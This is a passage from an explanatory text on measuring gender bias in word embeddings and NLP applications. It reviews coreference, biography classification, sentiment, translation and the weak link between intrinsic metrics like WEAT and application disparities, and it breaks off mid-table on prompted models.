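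The settings used after training also matter, because they can make the same model appear to amplify or reduce a bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer and changed only the number of denoising steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters. They also tested smaller models trained on data with a known bias, varying the guidance, a setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Stronger guidance raised the bias above its level in the data, while weak guidance with few steps brought it below.

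Roos and colleagues make no claim about amplification in the lawyer experiment, because they don't know the right baseline. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much, but not all, of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification disappeared once they accounted for the mismatch between short prompts and the detailed captions in its training data. This strongly supports the view that models mostly mirror their data, and it suggests that amplification shouldn't be measured against a baseline chosen for convenience.

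Not all of this carries over to text, because depth in a diffusion model isn't the same as depth in a text classifier, and neither experiment used word vectors. The lesson about settings carries over more directly. If a language model gives "she" a probability of 67% and "he" 33%, sampling from these probabilities yields "she" 67% of the time, while always choosing the likelier word yields "she" every time. Lowering the temperature, a common setting, to 0.5 favours likely words by squaring both probabilities and rescaling them, which yields "she" about 80% of the time.

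### Testing a design choice

A builder can test a design choice by changing one setting, keeping the data fixed and comparing the results for each group. For a résumé classifier, this means using the same embedding, labels, and training and test résumés. It helps to choose the error rates in advance because the conclusion can easily change with the rate chosen, as it does in the compression figures. For a shortlist, a sensible main measure is the gap between the groups' true-positive rates at the threshold the company will use, reported alongside both rates.

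Each version then needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose the gap is 6 percentage points before compression and 8 points after it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With one run of each version, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points and could easily be chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.7 points, and the difference is about three times the standard error. The test set must also contain enough suitable women, because extra training runs don't reduce the sampling error from testing on only 20 of them.

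If the new setting also changes overall accuracy, a useful control is an ordinary model with the same accuracy, perhaps a smaller one. A private model that performs worse for women than a well-trained ordinary model may perform no worse for them than an ordinary model that is equally inaccurate overall. Training a separate model for each group, as Subramonian and colleagues do, gives an estimate of how much of the gap comes from the data, but only if there are enough examples of both groups.

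Testing changes to one setting at a time can miss the effects of combining them. In the digit experiment, shortening the gradients and adding noise each lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 4 percentage points, but doing both lowered it by 20. A company should therefore test the final version with all its settings together, even if each separate change looked harmless.

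## Testing whether stereotypes reach an application

An application can use an embedding with strong gender associations without those associations affecting its output. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives each word the score a · v, where v is the word's vector and a is a list of weights learned in training. In an invented example, "Anna" has the vector (0.2, 0.6) and "Paul" has (0.2, −0.6), so the second number separates the names by gender. With the weights (1, 0), both names score 0.2. With the weights (1, 0.1), Anna scores 0.26 and Paul scores 0.14. The weights depend on the training examples and settings, so we can't tell from the vectors alone whether the gender difference will affect the scores.

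### What each experiment can prove

One experiment is to build the application twice, changing only the embedding. If the gap between men and women differs between the two versions, the choice of embedding affects it. The embedding's total contribution can't be measured this way, because no embedding is known to be free of gender and otherwise identical.

Another experiment keeps the system fixed and changes only the gender of a name or pronoun in the input. If the right answer doesn't depend on gender, a consistent change in the output shows that the system uses gender. The test also works on a commercial system that the tester can't look inside. But it can't identify whether the cause is the embedding, the labelled examples or some other resource. It also misses any disadvantage that comes from other words, such as the name of a women's college.

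Comparing error rates for real men and women does include the effect of those other words. But the two groups may also differ in their careers or in how they write about themselves, so a gap doesn't prove that the system uses gender.

### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

In "The nurse bandaged the farmer because she was bleeding", "she" refers to the farmer. Working out who a pronoun refers to is called coreference resolution. In American labour statistics for 2017, women were 90% of nurses and 22% of farmers, so a system that relies on the stereotype will choose the nurse. If "she" is changed to "he", the same stereotype leads to the right answer.

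*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences of this kind covering 40 occupations. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the majority gender of the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. Type 1 sentences, like the one about the bleeding farmer, require knowledge of the world. Type 2 sentences, such as "The nurse found the farmer and then treated her for a burn", can be solved using grammar, because a nurse who treated her own burn would have treated "herself".

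A system passes if it does equally well on both versions. None of the three systems that the researchers tested did. The scores are F1, which combines the share of correct links among those the system made with the share of true links it found:

| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical, with hand-designed features | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
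| Neural, with GloVe vectors | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The rule-based system had the largest gaps, although it used no embedding. It used hand-written rules and a list of how often each noun occurs as male or female in web text. Finding stereotypes in an application therefore doesn't prove that an embedding caused them.

For the neural system, Zhao and colleagues changed the embedding and the training text separately. The training text was skewed: over 80% of the people it referred to with gendered pronouns were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title. The researchers replaced names with neutral codes, which left a Type 1 gap of 21.3 points, and then retrained the system with different inputs:

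| Vectors | Training text | Type 1 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 21.3 |
| Debiased | Original | 7.9 |
| Original | Original plus a gender-swapped copy | 5.9 |
| Debiased | Original plus a gender-swapped copy | 1.1 |

Changing the vectors alone reduced the gap by 13.4 points, so the embedding contributed to it. Changing the text alone reduced it by 15.4 points. The two reductions add up to more than the whole gap, so it can't be divided into fixed shares for the vectors and the text. The system probably learned from the text to match genders and got each occupation's gender from the vectors, so removing either one removed most of the effect.

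The debiased vectors lowered the system's score on pro-stereotypical sentences by about 6 points and raised it on anti-stereotypical ones by about 8, while its score on ordinary text barely changed. Some of the system's earlier success on the pro-stereotypical sentences had therefore come from the stereotype.

Ordinary text also gives a better idea of how often the problem arises. When the researchers swapped the genders throughout ordinary test documents, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because the context usually contains enough other clues. WinoBias sentences are deliberately hard and show what a system does when the clues are weak, so the gap does not estimate how often users will see such an error.

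Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) published a similar test, Winogender, in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Its 720 sentences, which include versions with "she", "he" and "they", each mention a person by occupation and one other person, such as a paramedic and a passenger. Crowd workers correctly identified whom the pronoun referred to 94.9% of the time. Changing "he" to "she" changed a rule-based system's answer in 68% of sentence pairs, a statistical system's in 28% and a neural system's in 13%. The neural system linked "he" to the occupation 87% of the time, "she" 80% and "they" only 36%.

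In the American workforce, 38.5% of managers were women. In the list of noun genders from web text, only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female, and the systems never chose the manager as the person "she" referred to. The text under-represented women, and the systems reduced that small share to zero because they had to give a single answer. Rudinger and colleagues stress that their test can prove that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased.

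*WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original analysis for treating different forms of a pronoun, such as "she" and "her", as equivalent. Systems did worse on the object forms, so some apparent bias may be a failure to handle grammar. Testers should therefore compare the same grammatical form across genders.

Researchers can run the same tests on large language models without any special training. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added mistakes typical of second-language learners to WinoBias sentences. All the models tested became less accurate, mostly on anti-stereotypical sentences. In one pair of sentences with identical mistakes, a model correctly chose the housekeeper when the stereotype favored that answer. When the stereotype didn't, the model chose the carpenter, with the explanation that "housekeeper typically refers to a female entity". This resembles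 the 2018 finding that systems rely on stereotypes when other clues are weak, as they will be more often in text by people writing in a second language.

A model's confidence can also differ by gender, which matters if an application acts only on confident answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) compares several small open models' confidence with their accuracy. On WinoBias, Gemma-2-9B had the worst match between the two, especially for male pronouns, while GPT-J-6B was among the best and treated the pronouns almost equally. On Winogender, GPT-J-6B had the best match overall but did substantially worse on female pronouns, so equal treatment on one test evidently doesn't ensure it on the other.

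Some versions of WinoBias ask a model to fill in a missing word and compare the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers. The gap can shrink because the model becomes less likely to give either answer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a correction that reduced the gap in Llama 3.2 almost to zero but made the model much more likely to produce some other word. Testers should report the share of these other answers along with the gap. They should also write some new test sentences, because newer models may have seen WinoBias in training, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns.

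### Guessing an occupation from a biography

Recruiters sometimes search the web for people in a particular occupation, and a classifier can help by predicting what each person does. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

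The main measure is the true-positive-rate gap. For surgeons, this is the percentage of women surgeons the classifier recognises as surgeons minus the same percentage for men. A classifier that used only the presence or absence of words recognised 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Across occupations, this classifier's gap correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation, so it was generally worse at recognising whichever gender was in the minority. For two classifiers built on fastText vectors, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.82.

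Such a gap makes an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 15 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 9 women and 68 men, so women are 9 of the 77 recognised surgeons, or 11.7%. In general, if p is the share of women and t is the true-positive rate for each gender, the share of women among the people correctly recognised is

p × t(women) / (p × t(women) + (1 − p) × t(men))

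The number of women for each man is multiplied by t(women)/t(men), here 0.75, so the ratio of the rates matters more than the difference between them. Rates of 70% for women and 90% for men also differ by 20 points but leave women at 12.1%, while rates of 10% and 30% leave them at 5.6%. With equal rates, women would stay at 15%, so closing the gap stops the classifier from adding to the imbalance but doesn't reduce the existing imbalance.

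The loss compounds if one system's output becomes the next system's input. If the recognised surgeons go through a second classifier with the same rates, the share of women falls to 9.0%, and a third reduces it to 6.9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds and, as their data suggested, also had the gap widen as the minority shrank. Real hiring doesn't simply pass the same people through copies of one classifier, so this illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

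To test whether the classifiers used gender directly, the researchers removed first names from the biographies and swapped words such as "she" and "he". This changed 5.5% of predictions for a classifier based on which words were present. It changed 12.2% for a classifier that averaged the fastText vectors of all the words, but only 4.6% for a recurrent neural network that started from the same vectors. The first classifier had mistaken some women rappers for models and some male paralegals for attorneys, but no longer made these mistakes after the gendered words were swapped.

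### After names and pronouns are removed

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and all forms of "he" and "she" before training. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same. But the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each occupation (0.71 to 0.74), so the classifiers could still make the imbalance worse.

The remaining text still contained information about gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a neural network predicted gender from this text correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The words it relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation classifier also gave these words more weight once the pronouns were gone. Deleting more words wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many words correlate with gender, including words that describe the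 job.

The researchers tested the network trained on biographies without "she" on biographies that contained the word. It placed more attention on "she" than the network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the fastText vectors, which place "she" near related words that were in the training biographies. A company that deletes pronouns from its training data but not from new résumés could therefore get a surprisingly strong gender effect.

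The gap that remains after deletion may not be entirely unfair. Men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms, and a classifier may recognise some specialisms more easily than others. The network also gave some weight to "women" even in occupations where it recognised both genders about equally well, so attention to a gendered word doesn't always produce a gap.

Current language models show a similar pattern. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested a model on biographies from this dataset, asking for each person's occupation and varying the first name. The model had a higher true-positive rate when the name fitted the occupation's gender stereotype.

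In other tasks, newer models lean toward women instead. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), language models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Over 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while over 80% were men in only five. A model that writes about many women engineers could still fail to identify a woman as an engineer from her biography, so testing generated stories can't replace testing the application's own task.

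*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the biographies to study another feedback loop, in which developers repeatedly train language models on model-written text. It averages the squares of the gaps for different occupations, which gives large gaps more weight, so its scores aren't comparable with the average absolute gaps in most earlier work. For example, gaps of 2 and 20 percentage points average 0.11 as absolute values and 0.02 as squares.

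### The same classifier with different embeddings

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, changed only the embedding in a neural classifier for these biographies. They kept the vectors fixed during training, so the classifier couldn't adjust them. They also measured how well a second classifier could guess a person's gender from the first one's internal representation of the biography:

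| Embedding | Accuracy on occupations | Average true-positive-rate gap | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| GloVe with the gender direction removed from neutral words | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| GloVe with the gender direction removed from all words, and pairs such as "she" and "he" merged | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

This is direct evidence that the embedding can raise or lower the gap in an application. The vectors in the second row have weaker stereotypes than ordinary GloVe but produced a larger gap. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that these words' slight and inconsistent gender associations had partly hidden the clear signal from words like "she". Without this noise, the classifier could identify the person's gender more easily.

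Averages of absolute gaps also need to be compared with the average expected by chance. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the women and 80% of the men in each occupation, and the test set contains 50 women and 50 men from each. The measured gap for one occupation has a standard error of 8 points. Positive and negative errors don't cancel in an average of absolute values, so the average gap would be about 6.4 points even though the true gap is zero. A tester can estimate this baseline by shuffling the gender labels within each occupation and recalculating the average.

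### Aligning the embeddings of two languages

A company that has many labelled biographies in English but few in Spanish may want to use one classifier for both. To do this, it can align the two embeddings by transforming the vectors of one language so that words with the same meaning are close together. Rotation alone would preserve the cosines within a language, but common alignment methods can change them, and with them the gender associations they measure.

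Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings*, tested the effect on biographies without names or pronouns. They trained the same kind of classifier separately on each language's biographies, using that language's own embedding or a version aligned to another language. The table gives the average absolute difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points:

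| Embedding aligned to | English biographies | Spanish biographies | French biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other language | 7.26 | 6.56 | 11.58 |
| English | – | 7.13 | 12.96 |
| Spanish | 6.72 | – | 11.23 |
| German | 6.37 | 5.51 | 12.07 |
| French | 5.87 | 4.32 | – |

Aligning Spanish to English, the usual choice, increased the gap slightly, while aligning Spanish to French cut the gap by about a third. Aligning to French lowered overall accuracy on the Spanish biographies by only about one point. The researchers recommend aligning to a language with grammatical gender, and six of the seven such alignments in the table support this, with French aligned to German the exception.

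Most of these changes are small, and the researchers don't report how much the gaps vary between training runs, so the evidence for a general rule is weak. It is also unclear why grammatical gender in the target language should help. It is safer to conclude that alignment can change the disparity in either direction, so a company should repeat its test after aligning the vectors.

The researchers also trained a classifier on English biographies and then adapted it to Spanish with a smaller set of examples, after balancing the genders in the training data. The gap was 7.97 points with vectors aligned to English and 4.07 points with vectors aligned to German. But accuracy also fell, from 39.17% to 34.12%, which may explain part of the reduction. When they adapted a classifier from Spanish to English, the gap was between 8.47 and 9.52 points whichever alignment they used.

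A multilingual contextual model avoids the separate alignment step. Multilingual BERT was more accurate than the unaligned static embeddings in all three languages. Its gaps were also smaller, at 6.40 points for English, 5.28 for Spanish and 8.26 for French. Static vectors aligned to French had smaller gaps than multilingual BERT for English and Spanish.

### Scoring emotions

Sentiment systems estimate how positive a text is or how strongly it expresses an emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote 8,640 short sentences and gave them to 219 systems from a research competition. Many of the sentences form pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated", which should get the same score.

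Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems consistently gave one gender higher scores. More systems rated sentences about women higher for anger, joy and positive feeling, and more rated sentences about men higher for fear. The average differences in these systems were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. A difference of 0.03 could matter if a company uses a threshold to decide which complaints to answer first, but it may not matter when a company monitors the general mood of its customers.

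The systems that didn't consistently score one gender higher weren't necessarily better. When they scored the woman's sentence higher for anger, the difference was 0.042, and when they scored it lower, the difference was 0.043. In systems that consistently scored women's sentences higher, these differences were only 0.019 and 0.014. Gender changed the apparently neutral systems' scores more, but in both directions, so the differences cancelled out. Most of these systems also did badly on ordinary tweets. A tester should therefore report the typical size of the differences, ignoring their sign, as well as their average.

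This experiment can't show where the bias came from, because the systems used different embeddings, word lists, algorithms and training examples, and the researchers had too little information to separate their effects. Their own simple baseline, which used no embedding and learned only from the words in the training tweets, also showed a small gender bias, so the tweets alone were enough to cause some bias.

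In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled experiment to test whether associations in word vectors carry over into a classifier. They trained GloVe vectors on German Wikipedia and on social media posts about German politics. They then trained a linear classifier to label single words as positive or negative and gave it first names, which should be neutral. Like the classifier in the example of Anna and Paul, it received only a vector, so any difference in how it labeled two names had to come from their vectors and the weights it had learned from other words.

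The classifier gave male and female names different scores, and the researchers report that the difference in the embeddings passed into it unchanged. This is good evidence that stereotypes can spread through an embedding without any gendered labels. But the conditions were nearly ideal for spreading, because the classifier is linear and there is no sentence to provide other information. Correcting the classifier itself worked better than correcting the individual word vectors, because the classifier had learned associations that remained after the vectors were corrected.

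### Translating into languages with grammatical gender

The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but a Spanish translator usually has to choose between "doctor" and "doctora". In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so a system that writes "el doctor" changes the meaning.

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, combined WinoBias and Winogender into a translation test of 3,888 sentences. A program translates each sentence, finds the word for the occupation and reads its gender from the grammar. The researchers tested four commercial systems and two academic ones, covering eight target languages between them. These are some of the commercial results from 2019, with the differences in F1 points:

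| System and language | Correct gender | Male minus female | Stereotypical minus non-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

A system that translated every person as male would get 47% right, so an accuracy of 53.1% is poor. Microsoft's German system was the most accurate and did equally well on men and women overall. But it was much better at translating female nurses than female doctors, and comparing only the overall results for men and women would not have shown this. Native speakers agreed with the gender the program identified in 87% of the translations they checked, so measurement errors can't explain gaps of this size.

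The researchers then put "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The system could produce the correct gendered forms, but it often failed to connect the pronoun with the occupation. A stereotyped adjective next to the noun had more effect than the pronoun. As with the sentiment systems, the test doesn't show how much of the problem came from the word vectors.

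*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) uses a stricter test. It counts a translation as accurate only if its gender changes when the English pronoun does. A system that always writes "el doctor" would score zero on this test, though the older measure would mark it right for every male doctor. The paper also measures which gender a system defaults to when the sentence doesn't indicate one. On these measures, decoder-only large language models, now the dominant type, did no better than older encoder-decoder translation systems.

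## Whether measurements of the embedding predict the application's behaviour

Testing an application takes a working system and labelled examples for each gender, while WEAT needs only the vectors and some word lists. Developers could save a lot of work if the embedding with the lower WEAT score reliably produced the fairer application. Researchers call a score computed from the vectors an intrinsic measure, and a score computed from an application's errors or decisions an extrinsic measure.

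In the example of Anna and Paul, an intrinsic measure captures the difference between their vectors but not the weight that the classifier gives it. Halving that difference and retraining the classifier reduces the gap between their sentiment scores from 0.12 to 0.06 if the weight stays the same, but leaves it at 0.12 if training doubles the weight.

### Correlations across many embeddings

Much of the research on reducing stereotypes in embeddings assumed that applications would improve as a result. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They trained word2vec (skip-gram) and fastText embeddings and used them for coreference resolution in English and for hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. They kept the vectors fixed while training the rest of each system.

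To get a wide range of scores, the researchers made some embeddings less stereotyped and others more stereotyped. One method edited the training text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, and deleting sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. The other method, Attract-Repel, edited the finished vectors by pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart.

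After each change, the researchers measured WEAT again, retrained the application and recorded its gaps in precision and recall. They compared pro-stereotypical with anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences for coreference, and tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women for hate speech in English. In hate-speech detection, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags.

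If WEAT could replace application tests, it should correlate positively with the gap in every setting, but it rarely did:

| Application | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| Hate speech against men or women, English | Recall only: positive after editing vectors, negative after editing text | The same, but stronger |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | None | Precision only: moderate negative |
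| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | Precision only: negative | Recall only: positive after editing text |

In English hate-speech detection, lowering the WEAT score by editing the vectors moved the recall gap in the opposite direction from lowering it by editing the text. Pooling the two sets of results hid both relationships. Even before any editing, the precision gap depended on the embedding algorithm. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

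Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected fastText to be less predictable because it builds word vectors from pieces that words share, so changing how often "child" appears near "she" also changes the vector of "childish". They conclude that builders have to test the application. Finding a combination of word lists, algorithm and task in which WEAT predicts the application's behaviour would require the same application tests that WEAT was supposed to replace.

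### Matching the words

One objection is that the intrinsic and extrinsic measures covered different stereotypes. One of the WEATs compared mathematics words with arts words, while WinoBias tests occupations. There is little reason to expect the gender association of "algebra" to predict whether a system links "she" to the physician or the secretary.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the English experiments with WEAT lists taken from the application tests themselves. For coreference, they used the WinoBias occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used PMI to find words typical of hateful tweets, such as "idiot", of harmless ones, such as "thanks", and of tweets aimed at men or women, and then chose among the candidates by hand. They made 45 embeddings with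 different strengths of stereotype for each comparison. The table shows the rank correlations between WEAT and the gap in the application, with ranges for the three original WEAT lists:

| Gap in the application | word2vec, matched words | word2vec, original lists | fastText, matched words | fastText, original lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias Type 1, F1 | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
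| WinoBias Type 2, F1 | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.11 | −0.08 to −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.19 |
| Hate speech, recall | 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, F1 | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

For coreference, the objection was right. With matched words the correlation is very strong, even for fastText, where the original study had found none.

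But Katô and Miyao used the matched lists both to measure the embedding and to decide which words to edit, so the experiment changed two things at once. In the matched condition, they moved occupations closer to or further from "he" and "she", measured those same words and tested the system on them. In the other condition, they mainly moved words such as "algebra" and "poetry", which may have left the system's treatment of occupations almost unchanged. The high correlations are good evidence that the vectors of occupations influence a coreference system, but they don't show that WEAT can rank two unedited embeddings that someone has downloaded.

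A WEAT score of zero did not guarantee fairness either. Coreference systems whose embeddings scored zero still had an F1 gap of about 10 points between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Zhao and colleagues found, in experiments with gender-swapped text, that part of such a gap can come from the labelled text used to train the system.

For hate speech, matching the words helped much less. If male words move closer to insults, the detector should flag more tweets aimed at men, which raises recall but lowers precision. Suppose the detector at first flags 80 of 100 hateful tweets aimed at men, along with 20 harmless ones, so precision and recall are both 80%. If it then flags 90 hateful tweets and 40 harmless ones, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 69%, while F1 hardly changes. The matched correlations have these signs, negative for precision and positive for recall,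 but they are small, and only the correlation of 0.33 was statistically significant.

Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resolution depends more on single words than hate speech detection does. A coreference system has to decide which occupation goes with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet, however, can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

### Comparing contextual models

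Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One of their intrinsic measures was CEAT, a version of WEAT that uses contextual vectors taken from real sentences. For each model, they calculated how much the scores varied between groups, then correlated this with the variation in the application's results.

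For gender, CEAT had a correlation of −0.12 with each of two toxicity classifiers, 0.21 with the toxicity of generated text and −0.03 with its sentiment. To match the toxicity tasks, the researchers replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones. The correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose to 0.91, but those with the classifiers rose only to 0.04 and 0.17. As with the static embeddings, matching the words made a large difference in one application and little in others.

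The study can't rule out moderate relationships. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and only about a dozen of the models were suitable for generating text. The models also differ in size, architecture and training text, any of which could affect an application's disparities. Variation between groups doesn't show which group a model favours, so a model that favours men can get the same score as one that favours women.

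### Testing for gender information with a probe

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) worked in the opposite direction in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, changing the training data to reduce the application's disparities and then checking whether the model's internal vectors had changed too. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, by continuing to train it on labelled examples of a particular task.

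Besides CEAT, they used a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the internal vectors. Its score, compression, is the number of bits needed to record everyone's gender without the probe divided by the number needed with it. For 1,000 people, half of them women, the labels take 1,000 bits without the probe, and a compression of 4 means they take 250 with it. Higher compression means that gender is easier to extract from the vectors.

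For the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, the researchers compared the original training data with three altered versions. Oversampling repeats biographies of the minority gender in each occupation, subsampling drops some of the majority's, and scrubbing removes names and gendered words. The last two columns give the correlation between an occupation's true-positive-rate gap and its share of women, where 0 is ideal:

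| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Gap correlation | Gap correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the gap correlation, but compression hardly changed, so the vectors still contained gender information. To test whether this mattered, the researchers froze the rest of the model and retrained only its last layer, which makes the final decision, on the original biographies. The gap correlation rose back to 0.70. Training on the subsampled data had mainly reduced the last layer's use of gender. CEAT scores barely differed between the four models, so a builder could not have used them to detect this problem.

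In another test, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's pretrained weights unchanged and trained only a final layer on the subsampled biographies. This also reduced the disparities. Measuring RoBERTa's vectors could not have revealed the improvement, because the vectors had not changed.

Across all the coreference models, compression explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and CEAT explained 25%. For the biographies, compression explained 5% of the variation in the gap correlation before retraining and 30% after, while CEAT explained 4% and 5%. Compression was the better measure, but even in this study it is far from a full substitute for measuring the application's behaviour. After retraining, the scrubbed and subsampled models had almost the same gap correlation, although one had about half the compression of the other.

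The comparison also somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers ran it on the application's test data but measured CEAT on other text. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) instead ran the probe for the biography models on WinoBias sentences, and concluded that its correlation with the disparities depends on the dataset as well as the model. A builder therefore needs gender-labelled examples from the task, which are most of what a direct test of the application requires.

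### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes the whole model, so it can overwrite associations from pretraining. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a pretrained model's gender association survives fine-tuning. They first measured how strongly RoBERTa preferred "she" to "he" in sentences such as "She is a nurse", adjusting for how likely each pronoun was in general. They then fine-tuned the model on the *Bias in Bios* data without pronouns.

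Across the 28 occupations, this preference correlated at 0.43 with the disparity in the finished classifier, measured as women's true-positive rate divided by men's. When the researchers weakened the gender associations in RoBERTa's word vectors, the disparity barely changed, and the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. The correlation therefore may not mean that the classifier inherited its disparity from RoBERTa.

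The study's most informative test used a copy of RoBERTa with random starting weights instead of pretrained ones. After training on the biographies, its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model. Its disparities across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained model's, so training on the biographies alone produced nearly the same pattern.

A regression gave a similar result. A 10% rise in the share of women in an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of true-positive rates. A reduction in the model's preference for "she" as large as the one the correction made for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. The regression alone would be weak evidence, because the share of women in an occupation probably affects the pretraining text too, but the test without pretraining doesn't have this problem.

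Balancing the genders in the biographies did not remove the disparity in Steed and colleagues' experiment, although subsampling succeeded in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. Balancing can stop a classifier from using "she" as a shortcut. It probably helped only in Orgad's experiment because those biographies still contained pronouns, which Steed and colleagues had already removed from theirs.

Pretraining mattered more when the fine-tuning data rarely or never mentioned a group. Steed and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments and deleted every mention of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the training comments. The disparities between terms no longer resembled the original ones without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09), but kept nearly the same pattern with it (0.93). The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. A builder whose training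 data contain few examples of a group should therefore worry more about what the pretrained model has learned.

Some changes made before fine-tuning carry over. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model with an added objective that reduces bias, then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it again for another task without that objective. This could reduce bias in the later task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results because the first round of fine-tuning trains the model further rather than only correcting its vectors.

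### After prompting

Developers often adapt a large language model by writing instructions, with or without a few worked examples, and leave its weights unchanged, so no later training can overwrite the model's associations. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of adaptation in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, using WinoBias sentences and four models released in 2023 and 2024.

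They used the same measure before and after prompting. For each occupation, they compared how often the model chose it when the sentence contained a male pronoun and when it contained a female one. Before prompting, they took the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to possible continuations of the text. After prompting, the model answered a multiple-choice question. The averages below ignore the direction of the difference:

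| Model | Before prompting | Instructions only | Instructions and three examples | Correlation with the model before prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 points | 27.8 points | 25.7 points | 0.98 and 0.97 |
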